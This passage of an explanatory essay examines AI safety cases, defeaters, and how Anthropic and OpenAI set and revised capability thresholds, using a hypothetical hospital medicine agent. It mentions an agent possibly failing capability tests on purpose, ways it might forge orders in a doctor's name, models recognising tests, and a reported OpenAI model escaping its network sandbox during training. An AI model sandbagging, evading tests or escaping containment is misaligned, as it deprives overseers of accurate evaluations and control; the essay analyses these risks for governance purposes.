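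- **Deference:** AI advisers judge the system to be safe, and their judgement is at least as reliable as that of human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI systems become more capable. Each type of argument needs different evidence. An inability argument needs evidence about the most a system can do, while a trustworthiness argument needs evidence about what it will do in untested situations. A deference argument also depends on a trustworthiness argument about the advisers, so a mistake about them could affect every system they approve. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none received full marks on all three.

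The hospital's vendor cannot use an inability argument about wrong doses, because the agent's job is to order doses and it can order a wrong one. He could use one about something the agent is not supposed to do at all. For example, the board might worry that the agent could place an order in a doctor's name without the doctor's knowledge.

1. There are only three ways to do this: by getting a doctor's password, by tricking a doctor into signing, or by exploiting a fault in the ordering software. **(weakest step)**
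2. An agent that could do any of these on the wards could also do it in a realistic practice version of the hospital's system.
3. Version 4 failed at all three in the practice system, even after engineers had trained it on examples of success.
4. If version 4 had the ability, this training would have brought it out.
5. Version 4 will not gain the ability during the trial month.
6. So version 4 cannot place an order in a doctor's name during the trial month without the doctor's knowledge.

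The conclusion follows from the premises, and step 3 is a test result. Steps 2 and 4 are harder to establish, but engineers can investigate them by trying other practice tasks and other training. Step 1 is the claim that there is no fourth way, and a team that has searched for one and failed may not have thought of it. Clymer and colleagues single out the same difficulty, arguing that the experts who look for dangerous strategies are unlikely to think of them all, partly because users can connect a model to other software that makes it more capable.

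They suggest a more modest premise, that the experts are good enough at finding strategies compared with the people who might misuse the system. The vendor could support this by asking a second team to search without seeing the first team's list. If the second team found a fourth way, step 1 would be false. If it found only the same three, step 1 would be more plausible, though both teams might have missed the same thing. In their example, Buhl and colleagues also leave a margin for a year of improvements in the software and instructions that people use with a model, and for some further training. Once progress uses up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

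### Evidence from before the system was finished

Feakins and colleagues object that most work on AI safety cases considers a system only when it is ready for release. The developer tests the finished model, finds no serious problem and argues that the model is safe to deploy. In other industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they take the system out of service. Aircraft engineers test finished engines, for example against bird strikes, but they base their argument that a plane is safe mainly on their design decisions, and not on the fact that it didn't crash during testing.

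An AI developer could similarly explain what it removed from the training data to keep a model from learning about weapons, or why it rejected a design that would have hidden the model's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues think such evidence becomes more important as models become more capable.

The criticism is partly about the name "safety case". Researchers recommend safety cases for AI because nuclear and aviation engineers have used them for decades. If AI developers take the name but leave out most of the methods, that record is no reason to trust the result, and citing it would be equivocation. However, the criticized papers are somewhat broader than this suggests. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment but said that others could adapt their framework to decisions about training, and Buhl and colleagues said that a safety case could also help a developer decide whether to begin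 a training run.

The way British regulators treat risk gives a stronger reason to look at the whole of development. They expect companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the improvement. Suppose the monthly risk from the hospital agent is 0.8%, and a $10,000 dose checker would halve it. Under a fixed limit of 1%, the vendor could leave the checker out. Under the British principle, the vendor would have to install it unless $10,000 was grossly out of proportion to the injuries it would prevent. Tests of the finished agent could measure the 0.8% risk but not show which safeguards the vendor had turned down.

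Feakins and colleagues also offer this principle for handling a tiny chance of human extinction. If extinction counted as an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it would rule out every system. The principle does not solve that problem, because no cost is out of proportion to an infinite loss. Somebody still has to put a finite value on the loss or choose an acceptable probability.

It is also unclear how much we can establish about a language model from evidence about its development. An aircraft engineer can usually calculate what a thicker wing spar will do, but AI developers often have to test a model to learn what a change in training has done. Even so, the hospital's board would learn something from the agent's history. Version 3 failed test set T and version 4 passed it. The pass is encouraging if the engineers found and removed the cause of the errors, but it means very little if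 they trained version 4 on the questions that version 3 got wrong.

### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that writing safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects", because researchers would be trying to argue that a model is safe when they should be finding out whether it is. He expects that staff would be less likely to look for evidence of danger. He would rather have companies publish risk reports, which collect the evidence, reassuring or not, about the current and near-future risk of a catastrophe. He thinks a company could still include a safety case in its risk report for others to criticise, and should announce when it can no longer make a convincing one.

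A reader of the Redwood Research post doubted that the document's name would make much difference. He thought that staff who did not want to write about extreme dangers in a safety case would not write much more about them in a risk report.

Feakins and colleagues answer that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly, in which a company produces a document to confirm what it has already decided. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". They say a proper safety case requires its authors to gather evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. That is a fair account of what engineers mean by a good safety case. But a vendor who will be paid only if the board accepts his conclusion has the same incentives under either definition, so the reply doesn't answer Greenblatt's prediction about what people at AI companies will actually do.

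Someone could test the prediction by comparing how many known problems companies disclose in each kind of document. Little such evidence exists even for the older industries. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that few studies have measured whether they are, partly because serious accidents are rare.

Clymer and colleagues suggest paying a separate team to write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Decision-makers would read it alongside the safety case, as a court hears both sides. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. The ministry's decision is a reason for caution, but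 it does not show that risk cases and safety cases would work badly together. A separate team paid to find dangers would at least have no reason to overlook them.

### Defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, deals with the same bias inside the safety case. Reviewers attach defeaters to the argument, which are claims that would undermine a particular step if true. Whoever writes the case must refute each defeater with further argument and evidence, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Here are some defeaters for the argument about orders in a doctor's name.

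| Defeater | Step it attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse could connect the agent to her email, which would give it a fourth way | 1 | Refuted: the network blocks every connection except the one to the pharmacy |
| The agent might have failed the practice tasks on purpose | 4 | Not refuted |
| The vendor might install an update halfway through the month | 5 | Refuted: the hospital has locked the software |

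The vendor has not finished his safety case, because the second defeater is still unresolved. The table would remain useful after he finishes, since a new reviewer could see from it which doubts others had already considered.

Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish a measured claim, which reports a test result ("Version 4 passed T"), from a useful claim, which states what the result means ("Version 4 rarely orders a dangerous dose"). They require a theory that justifies moving from the first to the second, and so defends the bridge premise. They think current methods of testing AI lack such theories and give very low confidence.

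Assurance 2.0 requires the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. No defeater may remain except for risks that the argument's authors have openly accepted, and these should be negligible.

### Is this stricter than a probability?

Bloomfield and Rushby say that a safety case should deliver two judgements: how safe the system is, and how confident people can be in that assessment. The first is often a probability. Indefeasibility concerns the second, and a high level of confidence does not guarantee it.

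Someone who buys one of 1,000 lottery tickets can be 99.9% sure that it will lose, but a newspaper with the winning number could defeat that belief at once. Similarly, the hospital's board could be 99.9% sure that the agent is acceptable while knowing of an objection that nobody has answered. The board could go ahead under a threshold of 99%, but Assurance 2.0 would require it to answer the objection or openly accept the risk.

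Conversely, a board might have refuted every objection it could think of and still be only 90% confident, because it knows that boards like it have missed something important one time in ten. Indefeasibility and probability are therefore different kinds of standard, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Indefeasibility can be very strict when able critics have spent months looking for defeaters, but it becomes permissive when the only reviewers are tired or friendly to the vendor.

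The two standards are not fully independent, because somebody has to decide which doubts are credible and which risks are negligible. If the board ignored every doubt with a probability below one in a million, and there were 1,000 of them, they could add up to a 0.1% chance of a mistake. That might be acceptable for a medicine agent but far too high for a system that could kill millions. Bloomfield and Rushby also use probabilities, but they consider the available methods for calculating overall confidence in a safety case fairly weak.

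Indefeasibility is easier to reach when an argument depends on how something works. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two arguments that a nuclear power station cannot explode like a bomb. One is that the core does not contain enough of the necessary material. The other is that it does, but a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the material together in the wrong way. The first is much stronger because it leaves far less room for surprise. Similarly, "The pharmacy does not stock this drug" is a stronger reason than "The agent has never ordered it" to think that the agent will not have the drug given to a patient.

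For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend relying on an AI model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers understand. The vendor might defend an indefeasible claim that a filter blocks doses above the maximum. That claim would not cover a dose that is within the limit but meant for another patient, because the filter would let it through.

### What published safety cases rest on

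Most work on AI safety cases falls well short of this standard. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies published up to August 2025 and sorted the claims into three overlapping groups: that a system is safe, either outright or compared with another; that it is safe within stated limits; and that it is safe because it cannot do certain things or will refuse to. They found that authors most often claimed a system was safe under certain conditions and supported this with empirical evidence, such as tests and attempts by experts to make the system misbehave.

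In their table, about 40 studies explicitly use empirical evidence of this kind, while only six use evidence about how a model works internally. So the typical AI safety case depends on the kind of evidence Bloomfield and Rushby trust least. The studies are mainly research papers with proposals, templates and examples, and several are not about AI, so the figures are weak evidence about the documents companies use to make decisions. Feakins and colleagues add that none of the AI safety case work they cited had been through formal peer review.

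Lee and colleagues found three common weaknesses. Many authors did not say what level of risk was acceptable. Many also did not say how good the evidence had to be, for example how recent or independent. At most 10% of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release and to what the developer would do if something went wrong. Without that connection, a safety case may still circulate after an update has made it false.

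The first weakness is most serious when a developer claims only that a system is "no worse than" something else. If nobody has measured how often the hospital's pharmacists make mistakes, an agent that is no worse than they are could still be dangerous. Small increases in error can also add up. If the board accepts each new version of the agent as long as its error rate is at most 5% higher than the previous version's, every version could pass while the error rate nearly doubles over 14 updates.

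## How have AI developers set and changed their own standards?

Twelve AI companies have published policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Most rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. The developer chooses the thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether a model has reached one. How it handles unclear test results therefore matters a great deal.

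### Ruling out a danger and failing to find one

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that raises a beginner's chance of completing a hazardous laboratory procedure by 20 percentage points or more. The developer asks 100 volunteers to try a harmless version of the procedure. Of the 50 who work without the model, 10 succeed, and of the 50 who use it, 16 succeed. The success rate is 12 points higher with the model (32% versus 20%), but with so few volunteers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 points lower to 29 points higher.

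The developer can truthfully say that it has not shown that the model reached the threshold. But to rule this out, it would have to show that the model is below the threshold, which it has not done. If it repeated the study with 1,000 volunteers and got the same success rates, the interval would shrink to between 7 and 17 points, and the developer could rule out a 20-point rise.

| What the tests show | Rule 1: act only on proof of danger | Rule 2: act unless tests rule out danger |
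|---|---|---|
| The model is clearly above the threshold | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
| The model is clearly below the threshold | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards |
| The evidence is inconclusive | Ordinary safeguards | Stronger safeguards |

Both rules set the threshold at 20 points, but they put the burden of proof on different people. Under rule 1, a small study suits the developer, since weak evidence leaves it free to carry on. Under rule 2, the developer has to pay for either the larger study or the safeguards.

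Inconclusive results become more common as models improve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a model can pass them without having reached it. For example, a model that fails a textbook quiz about viruses probably cannot teach a beginner to grow one, but a model that answers every question might still be useless in a laboratory. Once models get full marks on such a quiz, the developer loses an easy way to rule the threshold out.

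A verdict can also change without any change in the danger. Suppose the hospital's board rejected version 3 of the medicine agent but accepts version 4. If version 4 makes fewer errors, the evidence has changed, and patients have a reason to feel safer. They have no such reason if the board changed only the threshold, by allowing more errors, or the definition, by no longer counting a late order as an error.

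### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy came to link capability thresholds to safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under ASL-2, the ordinary level, Anthropic trains models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guards against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. One threshold for ASL-3 is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

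Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company first applied ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its previous model had been far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2 to suffice. Opus 4 did clearly better on practice tasks, including some about acquiring viruses. Some of the outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, though it did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It added that it might remove the new safeguards if further study showed they were unnecessary.

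The new safeguards included separate AI models that scan requests and answers and block information useful for biological weapons. These models sometimes block legitimate questions too. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its servers, so that a thief would need longer to copy the model's weights.

In this case the evidence changed but the threshold stayed the same. Anthropic called its decision precautionary, which fairly describes the evidence but may suggest that the company did more than it had to. Anthropic explained in its announcement that its policy required the higher level if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it (rule 2). Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, so its policy required the higher level.

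### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic also had to rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4, and said it had. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not define ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy did give capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests chosen in advance to show that a model was nearing the threshold, and that the new policy left these out.

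Anthropic changed the meaning of "ASL-3" from a level of risk to a set of safeguards. Its old promise no longer fitted the new meaning, but the reason for the promise still held, since nobody can rule out that a model needs ASL-4 without some idea of what would require it. Anthropic had a rough idea from its capability thresholds, but it did not have the tests that would have let outsiders check its verdict. The word "quietly" in Obsolete's title is harder to defend, because Anthropic's website linked to a marked-up copy of the policy that discussed the change.

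Anthropic's (2026) online version log records other such changes. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but the change lowered the standard just before the company first had to meet it.

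Some of Anthropic's early rules were stricter than it could follow. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed and less thorough testing. Its first policy also mentioned a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic found that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions instead. These explanations are reasonable, since a deadline that forces bad tests does not make anyone safer, but in both cases the company relaxed its standard after discovering that it had not met it.

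### When the AI research threshold became hard to rule out

In March 2025 Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the first, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the second if it could dramatically speed up the improvement of AI models. For any model that crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from the model pursuing the wrong goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

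On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Similar doubts about Opus 4 had led Anthropic to act as if that model had crossed a threshold, but it still ruled out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.6. The definition of AI R&D-4 had not changed, but the standard of proof seems to have fallen, because Anthropic accepted evidence that it considered too subjective.

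Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6, having promised when it released Opus 4.5 to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It therefore did part of what the threshold would have required without conceding that the model had crossed it. That is a sensible response to inconclusive evidence, because the protection no longer depends on a verdict that nobody can reach with confidence. But if the affirmative case would have required anything more, Anthropic avoided it because of a judgement that it had itself called subjective.

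### The 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and amended the new text three times by the end of May. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold for AI research as it stood in November.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3, with amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | A model can fully automate entry-level AI research, with a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration | A model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or AI helps to double the pace at which capabilities improve |
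| What Anthropic has to show | Each model is far enough below the threshold, or has stronger safeguards | Risk reports estimate the risk from all its deployed models |
| If the safeguards are not good enough | Anthropic will not train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe | Anthropic may pause, but does not promise to do so alone |

The new research threshold is higher than the old one in some ways and lower in others. A model that could do everything a junior researcher does would have crossed the old threshold, but might not meet either half of the new one. But a company's AI systems might double its pace of progress even if none of them could replace an employee.

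The second half of the new threshold also describes the company rather than a model, so testing one model can't show whether it has been met. Anthropic has to compare its pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that AI, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic will always have to estimate how fast it would have advanced without Claude, because nobody can observe that.

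Version 3.0 described AI that could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one. In April, Anthropic explained that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and that it had intended the first.

The two readings set very different thresholds. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of the product of researchers' output and computing power. If AI doubles researchers' output and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. Researchers' output would have to quadruple for progress to double in speed. Anthropic said the amendment did not significantly change the substance of the policy, which is true if the policy had always meant a doubling of progress. For anyone who had understood it to mean a doubling of researchers' output, the amendment raised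 the threshold.

In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A company could give that reason for making a threshold either stricter or more lenient.

### Plans in place of promises

The last row of the table shows the change that drew the most criticism. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi, lists complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks, regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing costly steps the company had taken, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering out biological information very aggressively.

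Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. But Calvin's complaint was about what the company has bound itself to do, and past sacrifices do not bind it to anything. The April amendment confirmed that Anthropic remains free to pause, but every company has that freedom, so the amendment does not address his complaint either.

Anthropic argues in its defence that some measures work only if everyone adopts them. The new policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. This extends an exception in the old policy. Under version 2.2, Anthropic might have lowered its required safeguards if another developer had equally dangerous models without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk.

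The new policy also contains goals with deadlines. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to build an internal method, by January 2027, for finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants combined in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

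A goal with a deadline is easier to check than a promise of "acceptable" risk. But Anthropic itself judged whether its automated system beat the bounty hunters, and the standard depended on who took part. If few skilled people had joined the bounties, a system that beat them would have been easier to build. Anthropic also hoped that the method would help it stay ahead of state-backed attackers. Beating the bounty hunters supports that hope only with a further assumption about how much better those attackers are.

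### A threshold met by expectation

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was very close to its new threshold. It wrote in an August risk report that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed an uncensored copy. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

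These statements are compatible, because 1.97 is less than 2. But if the estimate could be off by 10% in either direction, the true figure was between about 1.8 and 2.2. In July, the threshold would have applied under rule 2 but not yet under rule 1.

On 2 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On 9 November it published the system card (a safety report on a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. A day later it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The account of this last filing comes from Zinner, whose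 article lists a bot as co-author but quotes the document directly.

The system card was about one model and the filing was about the company, so both could be right. The policy applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. Including expectations makes sense because if research takes six months to show up in test scores, a company that waits for the scores will learn in July that its progress doubled in January. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

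In November, the evidence moved from measurements to forecasts. Outsiders can do little to check them, because the filing does not name the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR said that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other developers. The secrecy would be more worrying if Anthropic had declared itself *below* the threshold. As it is, a mistake would probably lead to unnecessary caution. But readers cannot tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same verdict in August if it had counted forecasts then.

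On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. It has not published a measure of "good enough", so it will again use its own judgement to decide in January.

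### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI has often treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that the model had done so. It explains this practice in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document written for regulators. It applied the High level as a precaution for biological risks in July 2025 and for cyberattacks in February 2026.

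On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This is the clearest case in either company's history of a verdict that changed because of new evidence.

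The difference between the two statements is easy to miss. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) announced the crossing in its headline on 19 August, nearly two weeks before OpenAI reached its conclusion. The article describes a small-scale use of rule 2. If OpenAI's staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, they halt the process that triggered it. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

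OpenAI can release a model that it rates "Critical". CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a model with this rating that had helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The customers are security researchers who want to fix such flaws before attackers exploit them. The rating determines which safeguards OpenAI needs, and only OpenAI decides whether it has them.

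OpenAI defines "severe harm" differently in two policy documents. In the Preparedness Framework, it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework uses the much lower thresholds in California's law, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe harm under the second document but not the first. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, but a reader who sees it promise to prevent "severe harm" needs to know which document the promise comes from.

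### From thresholds to safety cases

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because models that can hack on their own had made it obsolete. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) repeated the company's promise to slow or stop work on any system it cannot adequately safeguard. He also called for national regulation, noting that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules.

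Eleven days after Lehane's article, an OpenAI model in training got round the barriers between it and the internet by exploiting a badly configured network service. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. On 28 September, the company called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. It described its new approach in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家's summary, OpenAI now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended, and accepts that this will delay releases.

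Here OpenAI changed what it has to show. A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, which a developer can often wait to assess until shortly before release. A safety case for training has to argue that the model will not do harm while it is still changing, or that it could not escape if it tried. Requiring such a case partly answers the objection by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late, but making one is much harder than measuring a capability, especially if the model can recognise tests.

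### What the policies leave out

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared all twelve companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and the median was 18%. A policy that combined the best passage on each criterion would have scored 54%.

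The policies were weakest on how a company decides that a risk is low enough, which is the subject that matters most for a standard of proof.

| What a reader would need to know | What Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| How much risk does the company accept? | No policy combines a severity with a probability |
| When does a model need stronger safeguards? | Eight of the twelve score 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and many use undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift" |
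| How well must the safeguards work? | No policy sets a measurable limit for misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round the safeguards |
| Why is that enough? | No policy proves that the safeguards would meet the company's own targets |

A developer cannot show that its safeguards keep risk to an acceptable level if it has not said what level it accepts. OpenAI has one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that improves itself. It applies when, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time to develop that it would have taken in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The two companies measure progress somewhat differently, but a developer could probably be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far short of OpenAI's.

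Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have limits. The scores rate documents rather than conduct, so a company can score badly for a vague policy even if its staff are careful, or score well for detailed promises it breaks. They also measure whether a policy mentions something, not how well the policy handles it. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious for a young industry, and Anthropic's score is for the policy it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the policy that came third.

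Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of two policies. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had referred to substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020 to 2024 rates. The next version referred only to "historical rates", without a number or dates. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards. Neither company clearly justified its changes. Anthropic published its reasons for version 3 of its policy, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of revising a policy openly, even though the revision removed the commitment to pause.

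Companies have an honest reason to be vague, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work for future models. They may also have a legal reason, since California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which makes precise promises riskier than vague ones.

Independent assessors could partly make up for this vagueness by checking what companies do. None of the twelve policies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. In November 2026, METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations began assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

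Outside assessors would find it harder to handle standards that depend on competitors. Google DeepMind's newer policy allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds to the risk rivals have already created, and Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Small increases could then add up, as with the hospital's successive updates, until the accepted risk was far higher, even though every company had kept to its policy.

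## When does a claim of safety or danger become unfalsifiable?

If a developer says its system is safe but never says how much risk it accepts, no accident can show that it accepted too much. People who warn about AI can similarly protect their claims by never saying when the disaster will come or what would show that they were wrong. Either claim might be true, but if it were false, nobody could find that out from experience.

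### Why nobody can observe security

Computer security has a simpler version of this problem. A bank password makes the argument in Herley's *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) easy to follow.

1. If a thief guesses the password and empties the account, the owner learns that it was insecure.
2. If no thief has guessed it so far, the owner does not learn that it is secure, because a thief may guess it tomorrow.
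3. So an observation could confirm "Someone will guess this password", but no observation could refute it unless the speaker says by when.
4. "Length is necessary for security" means that every secure password is long. To refute it, someone would have to produce a password that is both short and secure.
5. By step 2, nobody can observe that any password is secure. So no observation could refute the claim in step 4, or any other claim that something is necessary for security.

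Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. Anyone who calls the password insecure can reply that trouble has not happened yet.

Claims that something is *sufficient* for security are falsifiable. If a thief guessed a random password of more than 40 characters, that would refute the claim that such passwords are safe from guessing. But people easily move from saying that 40 characters are enough to saying that a password needs that many to be safe. Each long password that goes unguessed seems to support both claims, although no evidence could count against the second.

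This creates a ratchet in which a new attack, real or imagined, is a reason to add a safeguard, but no observation is a reason to remove one. Useless safeguards pile up, and eventually nobody can follow all the advice. For example, to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts without writing any down, a person would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

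Safeguards on AI models could also accumulate. Anthropic tried to avoid this by saying it might remove the extra protections on Claude Opus 4 if further study showed they were unnecessary. For that to happen, someone has to specify what result would show they are unnecessary.

Stating a probability makes a claim easier to test. Suppose a critic says that a thief has at least a 10% chance of guessing the six-character password each year. If so, the chance of fifteen years without a correct guess is at most 21%, and the chance of 29 such years is below 5%. A long run of such years would therefore be evidence against the critic's claim even though it names no date, but it wouldn't count against a claim that gave neither a rate nor a date.

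### Three attempts to escape

Defining security by something people can observe does not remove the need for a bridge premise. A bank might call its system secure if it meets ten design goals, such as locking an account after five wrong passwords. Anyone can check whether the system meets them, but the bank, like the hospital's vendor with his test set T, still needs the premise that meeting them prevents theft. A thief would refute that premise by getting in through a route the designers had not considered. If the bank also claims that the goals are *necessary* to prevent theft, no observation could refute that claim. Herley adds that when a thief does get in, people usually write another goal, which suggests that they cared about theft all along.

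People also call a system insecure if a bad outcome *can* happen, whether or not it will. One definition that Herley quotes requires a secure system to withstand every possible attack, including attacks unknown to its defenders. A system that met this definition would never suffer a break-in, but nobody can observe that an attack is impossible. Many things that can go wrong also never do. The claim "Without this safeguard, a break-in can happen" means only that the safeguard is needed to make a break-in impossible, so it gives no reason to expect a break-in.

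Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a defence is sufficient to prevent a certain kind of break-in, given assumptions about what attackers cannot do, such as solve a hard mathematical problem quickly. A successful attack would show that such an assumption was false. A proof that a defence is necessary rests on assumptions about what attackers can do, such as get hold of a bank's password file. No observation could show that these are false, because attackers who haven't done something yet might still be able to do it.

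Researchers could test the more modest claim that a safeguard *improves* security by comparing people who use it with people who don't. If they found no difference, the safeguard might still help. Herley points out that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless the ship sinks. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of people for several years to see whether a safeguard against it helps.

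His remedy is to state the conditions under which the safeguard should make a visible difference. "When a ship sinks, more people survive if it has lifeboats" is falsifiable, because anyone can compare survival in shipwrecks with and without lifeboats. People must also be able to check whether the condition was met. If the claim is about "a sufficiently motivated attacker", its defenders can always say that the attackers so far were not motivated enough.

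### A date and a named harm

The hospital's vendor says version 4 of the medicine agent is safe, and a critic says it is dangerous. Each could explain away almost any outcome. The table shows what changes if they first name a harm and then add a date.

| Claim | What would confirm it? | What would refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4 will never kill a patient | Nothing, while the hospital still uses it | One death |
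| Version 4 will kill a patient some day | One death | Nothing, while the hospital still uses it |
| Version 4 will kill no patient in 2027 | A year without a death | One death |
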